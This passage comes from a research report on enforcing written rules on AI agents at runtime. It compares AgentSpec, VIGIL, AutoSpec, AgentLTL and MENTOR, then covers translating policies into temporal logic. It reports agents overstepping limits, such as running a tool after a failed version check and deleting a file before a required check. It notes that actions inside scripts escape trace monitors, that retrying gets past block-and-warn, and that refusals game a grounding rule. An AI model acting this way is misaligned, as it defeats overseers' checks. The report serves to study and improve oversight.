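AgentSpec uses "trigger" for the event alone. In this report's terms, the `trigger` and `check` lines together are the trigger, and the `enforce` line is the consequence.

The event that triggers a rule can be an action the agent is about to take, a change in its surroundings, or the end of its task. The rule applies only if all its checks are true, so an exception must be written as a negated check and an "or" requires a second rule. There are four kinds of response: stop the agent, ask the user, run a predefined action, or tell the model which rule applies and have it plan again.

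Wang and colleagues call a rule "violated" whenever the event occurs and every check is true. A transfer to a friend therefore violates the rule even if the user approves it, so their violation counts show how often rules were triggered.

The approval half of the customer-data clause might look like this:

```
rule @customer_data
trigger send_email
check contains_customer_data
      is_external
      !customer_asked
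enforce user_inspection
end
```

This leaves two problems. The "user" is whoever gives the agent its instructions. For a support agent that may be the customer, so the retailer would have to send the question to a manager instead. Somebody also has to write each predicate as a Python function that returns true or false, with no value for "unknown". If `is_to_family_member` compares only first names, the agent can still pay a stranger who has the same first name as a relative.

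The checks themselves are fast. They took one to three milliseconds on average, in tasks that lasted about 10 to 25 seconds.

### How AgentSpec performed

The first test used a coding agent and 750 risky instructions from a benchmark called RedCode-Exec, with 30 instructions in each of 25 categories. The agent refused many of them and tried to run 422 programs. Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec detected over 90% of the risky ones. Adding up their results by category gives a more complicated picture:

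| | All 25 categories | Leaving out two categories |
|---|---|---|
| Programs the agent tried to run | 422 | 364 |
| Flagged by the rules | 333 (78.9%) | 333 (91.5%) |
| Flagged, then passed by an inspector as harmless | 58 | 58 |
| Not flagged | 89 | 31 |

In the two omitted categories, the instructions asked for code with a particular bug, such as a duplicate key in a list. The agent wrote 58 programs for them, but none contained the bug, so there was nothing to detect. Leaving these programs out is reasonable, and the claim of "over 90%" holds only if they are excluded.

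The researchers acted as the inspectors and passed 58 of the 333 flagged programs, or 17%. These were all the flagged programs in four categories. In one category, the rule flagged 24 programs for unpacking stored data with a Python module that can run hidden code, but the data was part of the program and did no harm.

If the inspectors were right, the rules caught 275 harmful programs and missed at most 31, a detection rate of at least about 90%. Most of the possible misses were in the side-channel vulnerability category, where the rule flagged only three of 25 programs. The test included no ordinary coding tasks, so it didn't measure how often the rules would interrupt a programmer's normal work.

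The second test gave a simulated household robot hazardous instructions from the SafeAgentBench benchmark, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without AgentSpec, the robot carried out up to 79% of the instructions in a category. With AgentSpec, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, though the rate in one category was already 0%. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, a loss of about one in 13 of the tasks it would otherwise have completed.

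One rule covered 96 of the 250 hazardous cases. It stops the robot from pouring anything unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. Like HIPAA's disclosure rules, it forbids anything not listed as allowed, so the robot can't fill a vase unless vases are on the list.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on eight self-driving scenarios in which the car had broken a traffic law or failed to finish its journey. With AgentSpec, the car complied in every run. The rules and the scenarios both came from FixDrive, an earlier project on repairing such failures, so the test mainly shows that AgentSpec can carry out known repairs. The rules can adjust how the car drives as well as stop it. One rule sets new distances for following, yielding and overtaking when another vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead.

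### When a language model writes the rules

Wang and colleagues also used OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, to write AgentSpec rules and their predicates. For the coding agent and the robot, they showed it a tenth of the risky cases and tested its rules on the rest. For the car, they gave it no example scenarios.

| Agent | Risky cases | Cases shown to o1 | Rules | Reported share of risky cases caught |
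|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 750 | 75 | 25 | 87.26% |
| Household robot | 250 | 25 | 10 | 95.56% |
| Self-driving car | 8 | 0 | 6 | 62.50% |

The robot figure is doubtful because Wang and colleagues describe 95.56% both as the share of risky cases caught and as the rules' precision. The share caught is recall, which they report as 70.96%. If 95.56% is the precision, the rules missed 29% of the hazards.

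Some of the model's rules were too narrow. After seeing examples of sensitive files, it wrote predicates that matched those files but not similar ones in the same folder. A rule about objects that shouldn't go on a stove missed a kettle full of wine. Other rules were too broad. Given the vague guideline "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring, including watering plants. Its collision rule made the car brake suddenly for any obstacle within five metres.

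The published conference version, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2026), still gives five out of eight for the driving scenarios in its abstract.

### VIGIL and the unvalidated motion estimate

An AgentSpec rule judges the action that the agent is about to take. VIGIL, which Li and colleagues published in 2026, judges that action together with everything that came before it. In the dashcam run described earlier, the agent used an unvalidated estimate of the camera's motion to line up two video frames. From these it produced a mask, which marks the moving objects. It kept three of the four rules:

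| Rule | What the agent did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sample the video at six frames per second | Sampled at six | Kept |
| Correct for camera motion before producing a mask | Corrected first | Kept |
| Validate outputs before handing them over | Validated the mask | Kept |
| Validate an artifact that needs it before another step uses it | Used the motion estimate unvalidated | Broken |

Every tool call looked normal by itself. But if the motion estimate is wrong, the mask can show a pedestrian as background, and the car's planning software will not try to avoid her.

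VIGIL finds the breach in four stages:

1. **Typed events.** Software outside the agent turns each tool call into an event with an action name, named arguments, a success or failure status, and an output. The motion estimate, M, appears as the output of the third event and as an argument of the fifth, which lines up the frames.
2. **Grounded policy.** VIGIL applies the general rule to the values in the trace. "Any step that uses x needs an earlier validation of x" becomes a requirement that a validation of M came before the fifth event.
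3. **Solver query.** A solver is a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. It receives the facts of the trace and the requirement. The trace contains no earlier validation of M, so the two contradict each other.
4. **Blocked call.** The solver identifies the smallest set of requirements that contradicts the facts, and this points to the fifth event. VIGIL blocks that call before it takes effect. The company decides whether to halt the agent, ask a person, or return to an earlier state and let the agent plan again.

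VIGIL is meant for *skills*, packages of instructions and tools that companies publish for agents. Their rules are in ordinary English, so a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, drafts the formal policy, but the model has no part in the verdict.

The language includes the absence, precedence and response patterns. It can limit a response to the next few events but not to a number of hours, so it could express the approval half of the customer-data clause but not the 24-hour deadline. VIGIL blocks forbidden and premature actions as they come up, but it checks duties to act later only when the run ends.

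### What VIGIL caught and missed

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 labelled runs, 72 of which contained a violation. They compared it with AgentSpec, with a language-model judge that read the whole run, and with Progent, which turns a policy into a list of permitted tool calls.

| System | Violations caught, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 | 95.8% | 89.6% |
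| Language-model judge | 48 | 5 | 66.7% | 90.6% |
| Progent | 40 | 47 | 55.6% | 46.0% |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 | 47.2% | 73.9% |

Nearly half of these runs contained a violation. If only one run in 100 did, the same error rates would give a precision of about 9%.

Much of VIGIL's advantage comes from tracking which file or value each step used. When Li and colleagues removed only the arguments from the events, recall fell from 95.8% to 63.9%. On two other benchmarks, where a single tool call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL did little better than AgentSpec. VIGIL's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 94.2% against AgentSpec's 91.9% on one benchmark and 96.3% against 96.0% on the other.

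VIGIL treats any event missing from the trace as not having happened. Li and colleagues state that this assumes the program collecting the events records all of them. That assumption failed in one of the violations VIGIL missed. A skill required the agent to check an archive before deleting the original file. The agent ran a script that created the archive and immediately deleted the original, but the trace recorded only that a script had run. A retailer's agent could hide an email in the same way, even unintentionally, by sending it from a script.

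One of the false alarms came from the drafting stage. A skill restricted *bulk* changes to a calendar, but the language model left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving one appointment.

Li and colleagues then ran VIGIL on 216 executions of published skills from companies such as NVIDIA, Databricks and Anthropic. It raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 34 of them as violations. They replaced outside programs with stand-ins that only logged each call, so VIGIL did not have to stop any live calls. They don't report how many violations occurred in the 172 runs without an alert, so this study can't show how many VIGIL missed.

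A Databricks skill told agents to stop if a command-line program was missing or out of date. The agent checked the version, didn't get the required result, and ran the program anyway, which clearly broke the written rule. In other cases, the written rules had gaps. For example, NVIDIA's instructions set no limit on retries, and the agent kept resubmitting failed jobs to expensive processors. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem.

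In a third case, the agent was using fuzzing tools, which feed software random input to find crashes. It turned on a memory checker but left memory limits in place, which can make the tools miss crashes. The skills gave instructions for each tool separately, and the researchers wrote the general rule from the checker's documentation. Some of the 34 findings therefore depend on what the researchers thought the rules should have been.

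### AutoSpec

AutoSpec, by Ma and colleagues, revises existing AgentSpec rules using traces that people have labelled safe or unsafe. In their worked example, a rule that flags every script that makes a network call wrongly flags nine scripts that only download software packages. AutoSpec compares the predicates that are true of the safe and unsafe scripts, finds that "uses a package manager" separates them, and adds it as an exception. In the next round, it finds a script that stole passwords over a connection the rule didn't cover, so it adds a second rule for scripts that read passwords and contact an outside computer.

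AutoSpec can add or remove a condition, add an exception or add another rule, and it keeps a change only if the rules then score better on the labelled traces. It chooses predicates from a fixed library of 16 to 24 for each type of agent, and never writes a new one or changes the event. If no predicate in the library recognises customer data, more labels won't help, though the remaining errors will show where a predicate is missing.

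The study used 191 traces from coding agents and 100 from simulated household robots. These are the F1 scores:

| | Original rules | AutoSpec, main result | AutoSpec, on the 30% of traces held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | 0.698 | 0.980 | 0.957 |
| Household robots | 0.493 | 0.933 | 0.842 |

Ma and colleagues say their main result comes from testing AutoSpec on traces it had not learned from, but their numbers don't fit this description. The robot result implies 52 unsafe traces, which is every unsafe trace in the dataset. Both scores also match AutoSpec's scores on the traces it learned from. For the coding agents, AutoSpec's result implies 48 unsafe traces, while the other methods' results imply 38, so AutoSpec and the other methods don't seem to have been tested on the same traces.

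The last column is probably a better guide, although the robot figure is based on only about 30 traces. The coding score may still be too high because a language model generated the safe examples from prompts designed to avoid triggering the security predicates, which makes them easier to separate from the unsafe ones.

In real use, some of the labels would come from people who approve or reject an agent's actions. If a manager approves requests without reading them, AutoSpec will learn exceptions from her mistakes. Someone should therefore review each new exception before it takes effect.

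AutoSpec's rules are easy to review. Ten practitioners rated the rules and a language-model classifier's explanations on a five-point scale. The rules scored 4.97 for ease of understanding and 4.83 for ease of modification, compared with 3.45 and 2.73 for the explanations.

### AgentLTL

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use the same temporal-logic rules to score finished runs, block tool calls and train models. A rule can refer to particular values in the trace, for example by requiring the agent to close every file that it opened. Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score for a run is:

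> C = 1 − (weight of the broken rules) / (weight of all the rules)

If three rules have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the agent breaks the second, it scores 0.7. Partial credit is useful in training because it lets a model improve step by step. It is less suitable as a safety verdict, because an agent could leak a customer file and still score 0.9 by following enough minor rules.

The tests used 12 types of procedure with made-up arithmetic tools. In one, the agent gets a list of numbers, sends the even ones to one tool and the odd ones to another, and combines the results with a third. Without enforcement, all seven models did worst on rules about the overall order of tool calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs but passed only 15.3% of the checks on overall order, so someone who looked only at its answers would have missed nearly all of these breaches.

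Elkoussy and Perez then tried two kinds of enforcement. "Block and warn" stops a call that breaks a rule but lets it through if the agent makes exactly the same call again. "Soft block" ends the run if the agent keeps breaking the same rule, with a limit of three violations. The table gives the average compliance scores:

| Model | No enforcement | Block and warn | Soft block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
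| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block and warn helped five of the seven models, which suggests that many breaches were mistakes the models could correct. Block and warn wouldn't protect customer data, though, because an agent could send the file by trying twice. Soft block gave the lowest score for three models, although the paper's text says four. When a run ends early, the agent never carries out the remaining required steps, and those count against it.

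Elkoussy and Perez used a small model, Qwen3-4B, for the training experiment. On 39 tasks of two types not included in training, its compliance score rose from 0.628 to 0.803 and its share of correct answers from 7.7% to 46.2%. These gains can't be attributed to the rules alone, because the compliance score made up only half of the reward. Correct answers and similarity to a reference solution made up a quarter each.

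The rules in these tests also came from reference solutions, which a program generated for each task. A company rarely has an exact list of correct steps for every job it gives an agent, so it would have to write more general rules by hand. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge this extra work and say they didn't study how mistakes in the rules would affect the scores.

A separate experiment on questions about software used a rule that every name or number in an answer must have appeared in a tool's output. An agent that refuses to answer satisfies this rule because it gives no names or numbers. When a stricter prompt improved the larger models' results, most of the improvement came from refusals.

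### How the four languages differ

| | Who defines the predicates | How much history a rule can use | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | The rule's author or a language model, as Python functions | Mainly the current state and the next action | Stop, ask the user, run a set action or have the model plan again |
| VIGIL | The system supplies basic tests on events; a language model combines them | The whole run so far, including which value each step used | Block the call and identify it; the company chooses what follows |
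| AutoSpec | Experts, in a fixed library | One event at a time, unless a predicate looks further back | Same as the AgentSpec rule it revises |
| AgentLTL | The system supplies tests on tool calls; authors can add their own | The whole run so far, including which value each step used | Log, warn, block or end the run; a lower reward in training |

In Wang and colleagues' definition of AgentSpec, a predicate receives the user's request and the trajectory so far, so a rule's author could write a function that searches the earlier steps for an approval. However, the language has no built-in terms for "earlier" or "the same file", so the author would have to program them each time. Li and colleagues chose not to add this kind of memory when they compared AgentSpec with VIGIL. AgentSpec caught 34 of the 72 violations in that comparison, and might have caught more if they had.

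None of the languages can determine by itself what counts as "customer data". VIGIL's basic tests compare text, so they can match a file called "customers.csv" but not the same file under another name. AgentSpec and AgentLTL accept any function that returns true or false. That function could be a language-model judge, which might recognise the renamed file but would also make the errors of a learned predicate.

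With VIGIL, the rule itself can also vary between runs, because the language model drafts the policy from the skill's instructions and the names that appear in a particular run. Li and colleagues suggest saving the drafts to make the system faster. Saving them would also let a company have someone approve one version and apply it to every run.

The more recent *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent may keep repeating a blocked call if nobody tells it what to do instead, a problem that also appeared in the work on the verifier tax. In one of its examples, a travel policy requires an agent to check the distance before booking and forbids flights under 500 km. If the agent tries to book first, MENTOR blocks the booking and tells it to check the distance. MENTOR also prevents the agent from ending the task while a required booking is outstanding, whereas VIGIL would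 report that duty as broken only after the run had ended.

### Testing rules on new cases

In all four main studies, the researchers chose or generated the rules for the tests. They also did much of the labelling, except in AgentLTL, where a program produced both the tasks and the rules. This was reasonable because few organisations publish agent logs together with the policies that applied to them. But a researcher who writes a rule and then labels the tests is likely to interpret it the same way both times, so the results provide little evidence about whether an outsider would reach the same verdict.

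Li and colleagues also left out runs whose instructions were ambiguous or whose trace lacked the necessary evidence. This makes the labels more reliable, but it would probably have excluded the courier's spreadsheet from the test. VIGIL's recall of 95.8% therefore applies to violations that a careful reader can identify from the trace.

Wang and colleagues say they used a tenth of the risky cases to develop their rules and the rest to test them. However, both sets came from the same risk categories, and they wrote the rules from the benchmark's descriptions of those risks. A rule about pouring liquids onto electronics may work well on 90 new examples of that accident without covering other kinds.

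The later studies provide a rough check, because both of them tried AgentSpec rules on household robots, with tasks from the same benchmark:

| Study | Source of the AgentSpec rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Written from the benchmark's risk descriptions | The robot completed no hazardous tasks |
| Li and colleagues | Adapted by VIGIL's developers | Caught 93.1% of violations |
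| Ma and colleagues | Existing expert rules for AgentSpec | Caught 32.7% of unsafe traces |

The last study used new traces from a different agent and its own definition of "unsafe", which included carrying liquids near electronics and approaching danger zones without precautions. The expert rules raised no false alarms on these traces, but they missed 35 of the 52 unsafe ones. On coding tasks, the expert rules missed only one unsafe trace but raised 31 false alarms.

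AgentSpec worked the same way in each study, but the rules, agents and labels differed. Before the retailer relies on a set of rules, it should test them on traces from its own agents, labelled by someone who didn't write the rules. Those traces should include ordinary work and some kinds of breach that the rules' author hadn't been told about.

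## Translating written policy into formal rules

A person or a language model translated most of the rules these systems enforce from ordinary English into formulas. A program can check that a formula is *well formed*, meaning that it follows the grammar of the formal language, but not that it matches what the author meant. When a language model left the word "bulk" out of a rule about calendar changes, VIGIL enforced the faulty version.

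Suppose the retailer has a new agent for handling returns, and writes this rule for its busiest month:

> The agent must first pass its security review, then go live and stay live until the end of December.

Two careful people might translate it differently:

> Loose: ◇( review ∧ ◇□live )
>
> Strict: ( ¬live U review ) ∧ ◇( review ∧ ◇□live )

Here, "review" is true on the day the agent passes its review, and "live" is true on each day it serves customers. The record runs from 1 to 31 December. Both formulas require a review and, on that day or later, an unbroken live period that lasts until the 31st. The strict one adds that the agent must not be live before the review. This record separates them:

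| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 December | The agent is live but has not passed its review |
| 2 December | The agent passes its review and is still live |
| 3 to 31 December | The agent is live every day |

The rule counts as kept under the loose formula and broken under the strict one. A company that monitored compliance with the loose formula would get a report of no violations after letting an unreviewed agent serve customers for a day.

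The retailer's sentence has the same structure as a robot instruction in a benchmark for translation systems: "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there." The benchmark's answer key uses the loose reading. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), who found the instruction and discuss it in *NEUROSTAR*, prefer the strict reading because whoever wrote the instruction presumably included "first" for a reason.

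Shorter sentences can be just as ambiguous. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) gives three readings of "every request is followed by a grant", in which the grant comes in the same step, in the next step or at any later time. "Every agent can prevent a breach" could mean that all the agents can prevent the same breach or that each can prevent a different one. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) records two correct formulas for sentences of this kind.

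### How often language models translate correctly

In their review of 38 studies, Dantas and colleagues call translation the bottleneck in using formal methods to make AI agents safe. Their main figure is that only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a planning language kept the intended meaning.

Both ends of that range come from *Planetarium*, a benchmark by Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024). The planning language PDDL is used to describe a starting situation and a goal, and a separate program searches for a series of actions that leads from one to the other. The benchmark has 145,918 English descriptions, each with a correct PDDL version, covering three toy settings: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Zuo and colleagues generated the descriptions from templates, and some list every fact ("b1 is on the table") while others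 summarise ("all blocks are in a single tower").

Two PDDL files can look different and describe the same task. To compare them, Zuo and colleagues turn each file into a graph of objects and facts, add any facts that must be true whenever the goal is met, and look for a one-to-one match between the graphs. By this test, GPT-4o did much worse than simpler checks suggested:

| Check on GPT-4o's output | Share that passed |
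|---|---|
| The file follows PDDL's grammar | 96.1% |
| A planner can solve the problem | 94.4% |
| The problem is the one in the description | 24.8% |

About three in four of the solvable problems therefore did not match what was asked for. The 34.2% figure is for a smaller model, Gemma 2 27B, after training on the benchmark's own examples.

Some of these errors were less serious than they sound. The models often added object types, which two of the three settings don't use, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored that mistake. The figure is also only indirect evidence about safety rules, because PDDL problems describe a situation and a goal, while a safety rule describes what must happen over time.

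It is also out of date for the best models. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested three newer models on about 60 Planetarium problems. They also tried 60 harder problems that involve durations or quantities. For the harder set, they had no test of equivalent meaning, so they measured exact matches with a reference file, apart from the names of objects. The table shows results without worked examples in the prompt:

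| Model | Planetarium: correct meaning at first attempt | Harder set: passed all automatic checks after repairs | Harder set: matched the reference after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.3% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 98.3% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.7% | 93.3% | 25.0% |

Part of the improvement may come from easier problems. About 80% of the problems in the full benchmark contain more than 40 facts, while those in Rosa and colleagues' classical sets average about 18. The benchmark has also been public since 2024, so the newer models may have seen it in training. But GPT-4.1-mini failed on most of the same sample, so the stronger models are probably much better at this.

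The last column is harder to interpret, because a file can differ from the reference and still describe the task correctly. The automatic checks don't reliably establish whether it does. One of them is a language model that compares each file with the description. The researchers inspected 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. The model had accepted three unfaithful files and rejected eight faithful ones. Cohen's kappa was about 0.08, barely better than chance, though the sample was small.

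Stronger models aren't necessarily better judges of translations. Aruta and colleagues had experts write 1,100 sentences and formulas about what groups of agents can guarantee. The open model Llama-3.3-70B agreed most with the experts about which translations were correct. The strongest proprietary models agreed least, because they rejected faithful paraphrases, sometimes including their own. With Llama as the judge, a small model trained on the dataset scored 84% and the best proprietary model scored 86%, though a different judge would have produced different scores.

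Results from practical work are encouraging but narrow. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) had six models translate goals that video-game testers had written informally. Each model translated more than 92% correctly, and the best reached 96%. The researchers work for a planning company. A tester's goal is also usually simpler than a policy clause with exceptions and deadlines.

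Dantas and colleagues report that leading models produce well-formed temporal logic formulas more than 90% of the time, but that no study in their review shows models getting the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time in open-ended settings. This part of the review rests on few studies. When three of the reviewers later repeated the screening, they all judged that three of the temporal logic papers did not meet the review's criteria, because those papers don't involve agents.

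### People make the same mistakes

Relying on a human translator instead is also risky. Anand and colleagues cite Czepa and colleagues (2019) and Greenman and colleagues (2023) as evidence that experts, too, find it difficult to formalise requirements. The wrong specifications that Dwyer and colleagues found in the 1990s also came from people who wrote or studied formulas.

One easy mistake is to leave out the □ at the start. Without it, the formula send(x) → ◇⁻approve(x) applies only to the first moment of the record, though it looks like a rule about every transfer. An agent that waits one step before sending can therefore make unapproved transfers without violating the formula.

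Saha and colleagues found errors in the answer keys researchers use to score systems that translate sentences into formulas. They removed 18 sentence-formula pairs, 5.7% of the total, from four benchmarks because the formula was wrong, was always true or always false, or changed meaning when applied to a finite record. In one benchmark, 76 of the 100 test pairs also appeared in the training data.

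### Clearer sentences and better translators

Sentence templates reduce the number of ways to read a rule. The NL2LTL tool, for example, sorts each sentence into one of a fixed set of patterns and fills in the matching formula. This works only for sentences that fit a pattern, but many safety rules do. Aruta and colleagues object that NL2LTL's input sentences are too close to the syntax of the logic.

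One set of results gives some idea of how much clear wording helps. Saha and colleagues scored several systems on two benchmarks, first with all the usable sentences and then without the 60 (31%) whose strict and loose readings differ. They also reworded seven of the remaining sentences to remove unclear references such as "there".

| System | Robot instructions, all | Robot instructions, clear only | Pattern sentences, all | Pattern sentences, clear only |
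|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaRule, which learns guidelines from examples | 77.6% | 88.1% | 78.9% | 81.6% |
| Ordinary prompt with five examples | 86.2% | 93.4% | 76.5% | 97.4% |
| NeuroSTAR | 87.8% | 96.4% | 75.8% | 100.0% |

An ordinary prompt scored 21 points higher on the pattern sentences when the ambiguous ones were removed. That exceeds the largest gap between any two systems in the table on the same sentences, about 18 points. Many apparent translation errors were disagreements with the answer key about what an unclear sentence meant.

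NeuroSTAR is Saha and colleagues' own system, and it uses the fact that a program can compare formulas exactly. It works in rounds:

1. Two language models, each at two settings for randomness, write four candidate formulas.
2. A program turns each formula into an automaton and finds short records on which the candidates disagree.
3. Language-model judges decide whether the original sentence allows each of those records.
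4. The models receive these decisions and revise their formulas, until a candidate needs few corrections and closely matches another.

In the December example, the program would find a record in which the agent is live before its review. A judge would then only have to decide whether the sentence allows that, which is easier than writing a formula.

Saha and colleagues report gains on clear sentences of 8 to 18 percentage points over AdaRule, the previous best system, and about three points over an ordinary prompt. On the robot instructions, three points is two or three sentences out of 84. The ordinary prompt's score is an average over the four models and settings, so the gap to the best of them may be smaller.

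### Breaking up requirements and asking the author

Another method, Req2LTL, breaks a requirement into a hierarchy of simpler parts and then translates them. According to Dantas and colleagues, this reduces errors of meaning but doesn't eliminate them. Andresel and colleagues point out that Req2LTL's developers haven't released the full program or their industrial data, which makes the results hard to compare with others.

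The second, nl2spec, shows the author which piece of the formula came from which phrase, so she can correct one piece without rewriting the rest. For the December rule, she might see that nothing in the formula came from "first". Dantas and colleagues report that errors persist for new or ambiguous requirements even when the system asks questions.

Questions about records are probably easier to answer than questions about formulas. The LLMon system generates several interpretations of a requirement and shows the user records, called traces, that distinguish them. A user who can't read logical notation can still say whether an agent may serve customers on 1 December if it passes its review on 2 December.

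### Checking rules against each other

LTLGuard, a system by Andresel and colleagues, helps small language models, which a company can run on its own computers, translate sentences into formulas. It looks up translations of similar sentences, restricts the model's output to well-formed formulas, and passes the resulting set to a solver. If no record can satisfy all the formulas, the solver returns a small group that conflict, which the model or the engineer can revise.

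Each remedy needs measuring because it can reduce accuracy. In one test on 70 sentences, the best of four small models gave the right meaning 68.5% of the time with a simple prompt. Adding only the grammar of temporal logic to the prompt lowered its accuracy to 34.2%. The other three models also got worse.

A solver can miss conflicts between conditional rules. Suppose the retailer has these two:

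> □( request → answer )
>
> □( request → ¬answer )

Suppose one rule requires an agent to answer each refund request on the day it arrives, and another forbids same-day answers because a supervisor reviews requests overnight. A solver will report that the rules are consistent, since a month without requests satisfies both vacuously. To find the conflict, the author has to add ◇request, which requires at least one request to occur. Even consistent rules can be wrong, and both versions of the December rule, for example, would pass this check.

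### Long clauses and missing words

Real policies are longer than benchmark sentences. Saha and colleagues also tried NeuroSTAR on 108 sections of Virginia's driving code, which average 273 words, compared with nine words for the robot instructions. The four first drafts had the same meaning for 87% of the robot instructions but only 25% of the driving-code sections.

These laws have no answer key, so for each of 106 formulas, the researchers took one of the shortest records that broke the formula and judged whether it also broke the law. For 89 formulas (84%), a majority said it did.

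This test can show that a formula is too strict, but not that it is too lenient. One of the laws requires drivers to pull over for an approaching emergency vehicle as quickly as conditions permit, and to stay there until it has passed. Saha and colleagues present the formula for this law as an example of the system's strengths, but it replaces "as quickly as conditions permit" with "eventually". A record in which the driver never stops violates both the law and the formula. But a driver who ignores an ambulance and parks by the kerb an hour later satisfies the formula, because the ambulance has already passed and the driver doesn't have to wait for it.

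They name missing vocabulary as the main limitation. The formulas could use only a list of 352 predicates that a language model had written in advance, and the list often had no predicate for a distance, a speed or a named road. The law on aggressive driving describes several offences, such as following too closely, but its formula is only □¬aggressive_driving, which leaves the whole definition to whoever evaluates the predicate.

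When a clause needs a predicate that doesn't exist, a translator should be able to return "unsupported" and name the missing predicate. NeuroSTAR rejects any formula with an unknown predicate and prompts the model to try again, which probably leads it to force the clause into the existing predicates. LTLGuard's prompt does let the model answer that a text has nothing to do with temporal logic, but that doesn't cover a relevant clause with a missing predicate. Saha and colleagues didn't test an "unsupported" answer, so its benefit is a guess. For the retailer, it would at least show the author where she has to define a new predicate, name a decision-maker or leave the question to an auditor.

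### Testing a translated rule

The author of a rule doesn't need to read formulas to test one, but she does need to write down some verdicts before she sees what the formula gives. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Write a few short records that clearly keep the rule and a few that clearly break it. Where possible, make each bad record differ from a good one in a single event, so that a wrong verdict points to the faulty part.
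2. Add borderline records, and decide them or name the person who will.
3. Run the formula on all the records and look into every disagreement.
4. Have a program generate more records, including some that the formula accepts, some that it rejects and some on which it differs from a rival translation. The author judges these without seeing the formula's verdicts.
5. Ask someone who hasn't seen the original sentence to put the formula back into plain language, and have the author read the result.

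For the December rule, steps 1 to 3 might give this:

| Record | Author's verdict | Loose formula | Strict formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes review on the 1st, live from the 2nd to the 31st | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Live all month, passes review on the 2nd | Broken | Kept | Broken |
| Live all month, never reviewed | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Passes review on the 1st, live only on the 31st | Broken | Kept | Kept |
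| Passes review on the 1st, live from the 2nd except for one day of maintenance | Unsure | Kept | Kept |

The fourth record shows a mistake in both formulas. The part ◇□live means that from some day onwards the agent is always live. If the record ends on the 31st, being live on that one day is enough to satisfy this part. The author could require the agent to be live on every day after its review, but then a day of maintenance would break the rule, so she also has to decide the fifth case.

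Translating the formula back into English could have exposed the same mistake: "The agent passes its review, and on that day or later there is a day from which it is live until the 31st." The translator shouldn't see the original policy sentence, because they could easily repeat its wording without noticing that the formula differs.

Anand and colleagues automate part of this procedure in MENTOR. One language model translates a company manual into temporal logic, while another writes test records from the manual and labels each one compliant or noncompliant. A program compares the labels with the formula's results, and a third model resolves any remaining disagreements. Anand and colleagues say that agreement is some evidence of a correct translation but doesn't prove it. For example, if both models interpret "first" loosely, the formula will pass every test. NeuroSTAR has the same weakness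 because it stops when all its candidates agree, even if they are all wrong.

Tests on short records can also miss faults that take longer to appear. For the driving laws, NeuroSTAR showed its judges records of at most ten steps. With one step per day, such records couldn't reveal that a 30-day deadline had become a 40-day one. The author can add longer records around each deadline, such as one with a notice on day 30 and one with a notice on day 31.

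The tests also take every predicate's value as given, so they can't detect a classifier's errors. And the author can't test situations that she hasn't imagined and no program has generated.

A program can prove that two formulas are equivalent, but it can't prove that a formula matches the author's intent, because that intent isn't written as a formula. The company should therefore state whether the English text or the formula takes precedence when they differ. When a real case exposes a difference, the company can add the record of that case to its tests and rerun them all after each change to the rule.

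## If-then rules in company safety frameworks and law

Several AI developers have written rules about catastrophic misuse of their models as if-then commitments. Nobody has a record of such misuse, so the developers can't easily test these rules before they take effect, as the retailer can with a dozen short records.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea of if-then rules in 2023, sets out their form in his Carnegie Endowment primer. If an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer must delay deployment or further development until they are. In his main example, the trigger is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He adds in his notes that the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and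 that a chance above 10% would count as substantial. He does not specify how much damage would count as catastrophic.

The consequence is that the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain its *weights*, the learned numbers that make it work. A developer that can't do both shouldn't deploy or even store the model.

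Karnofsky favored the conditional form mainly because people who disagree about the danger can accept the same text. Those who expect dangerous models soon will expect the safeguards soon too, while those who expect none for decades will see a promise that requires little beyond some testing. The form also gives testers a definite question to answer and lets a company plan ahead, for example by hiring security staff before it needs them. Companies can also try out safeguards and tests that regulators might later require. Karnofsky didn't expect voluntary promises to be enough in the long run, because companies would still race towards large commercial opportunities.

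### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

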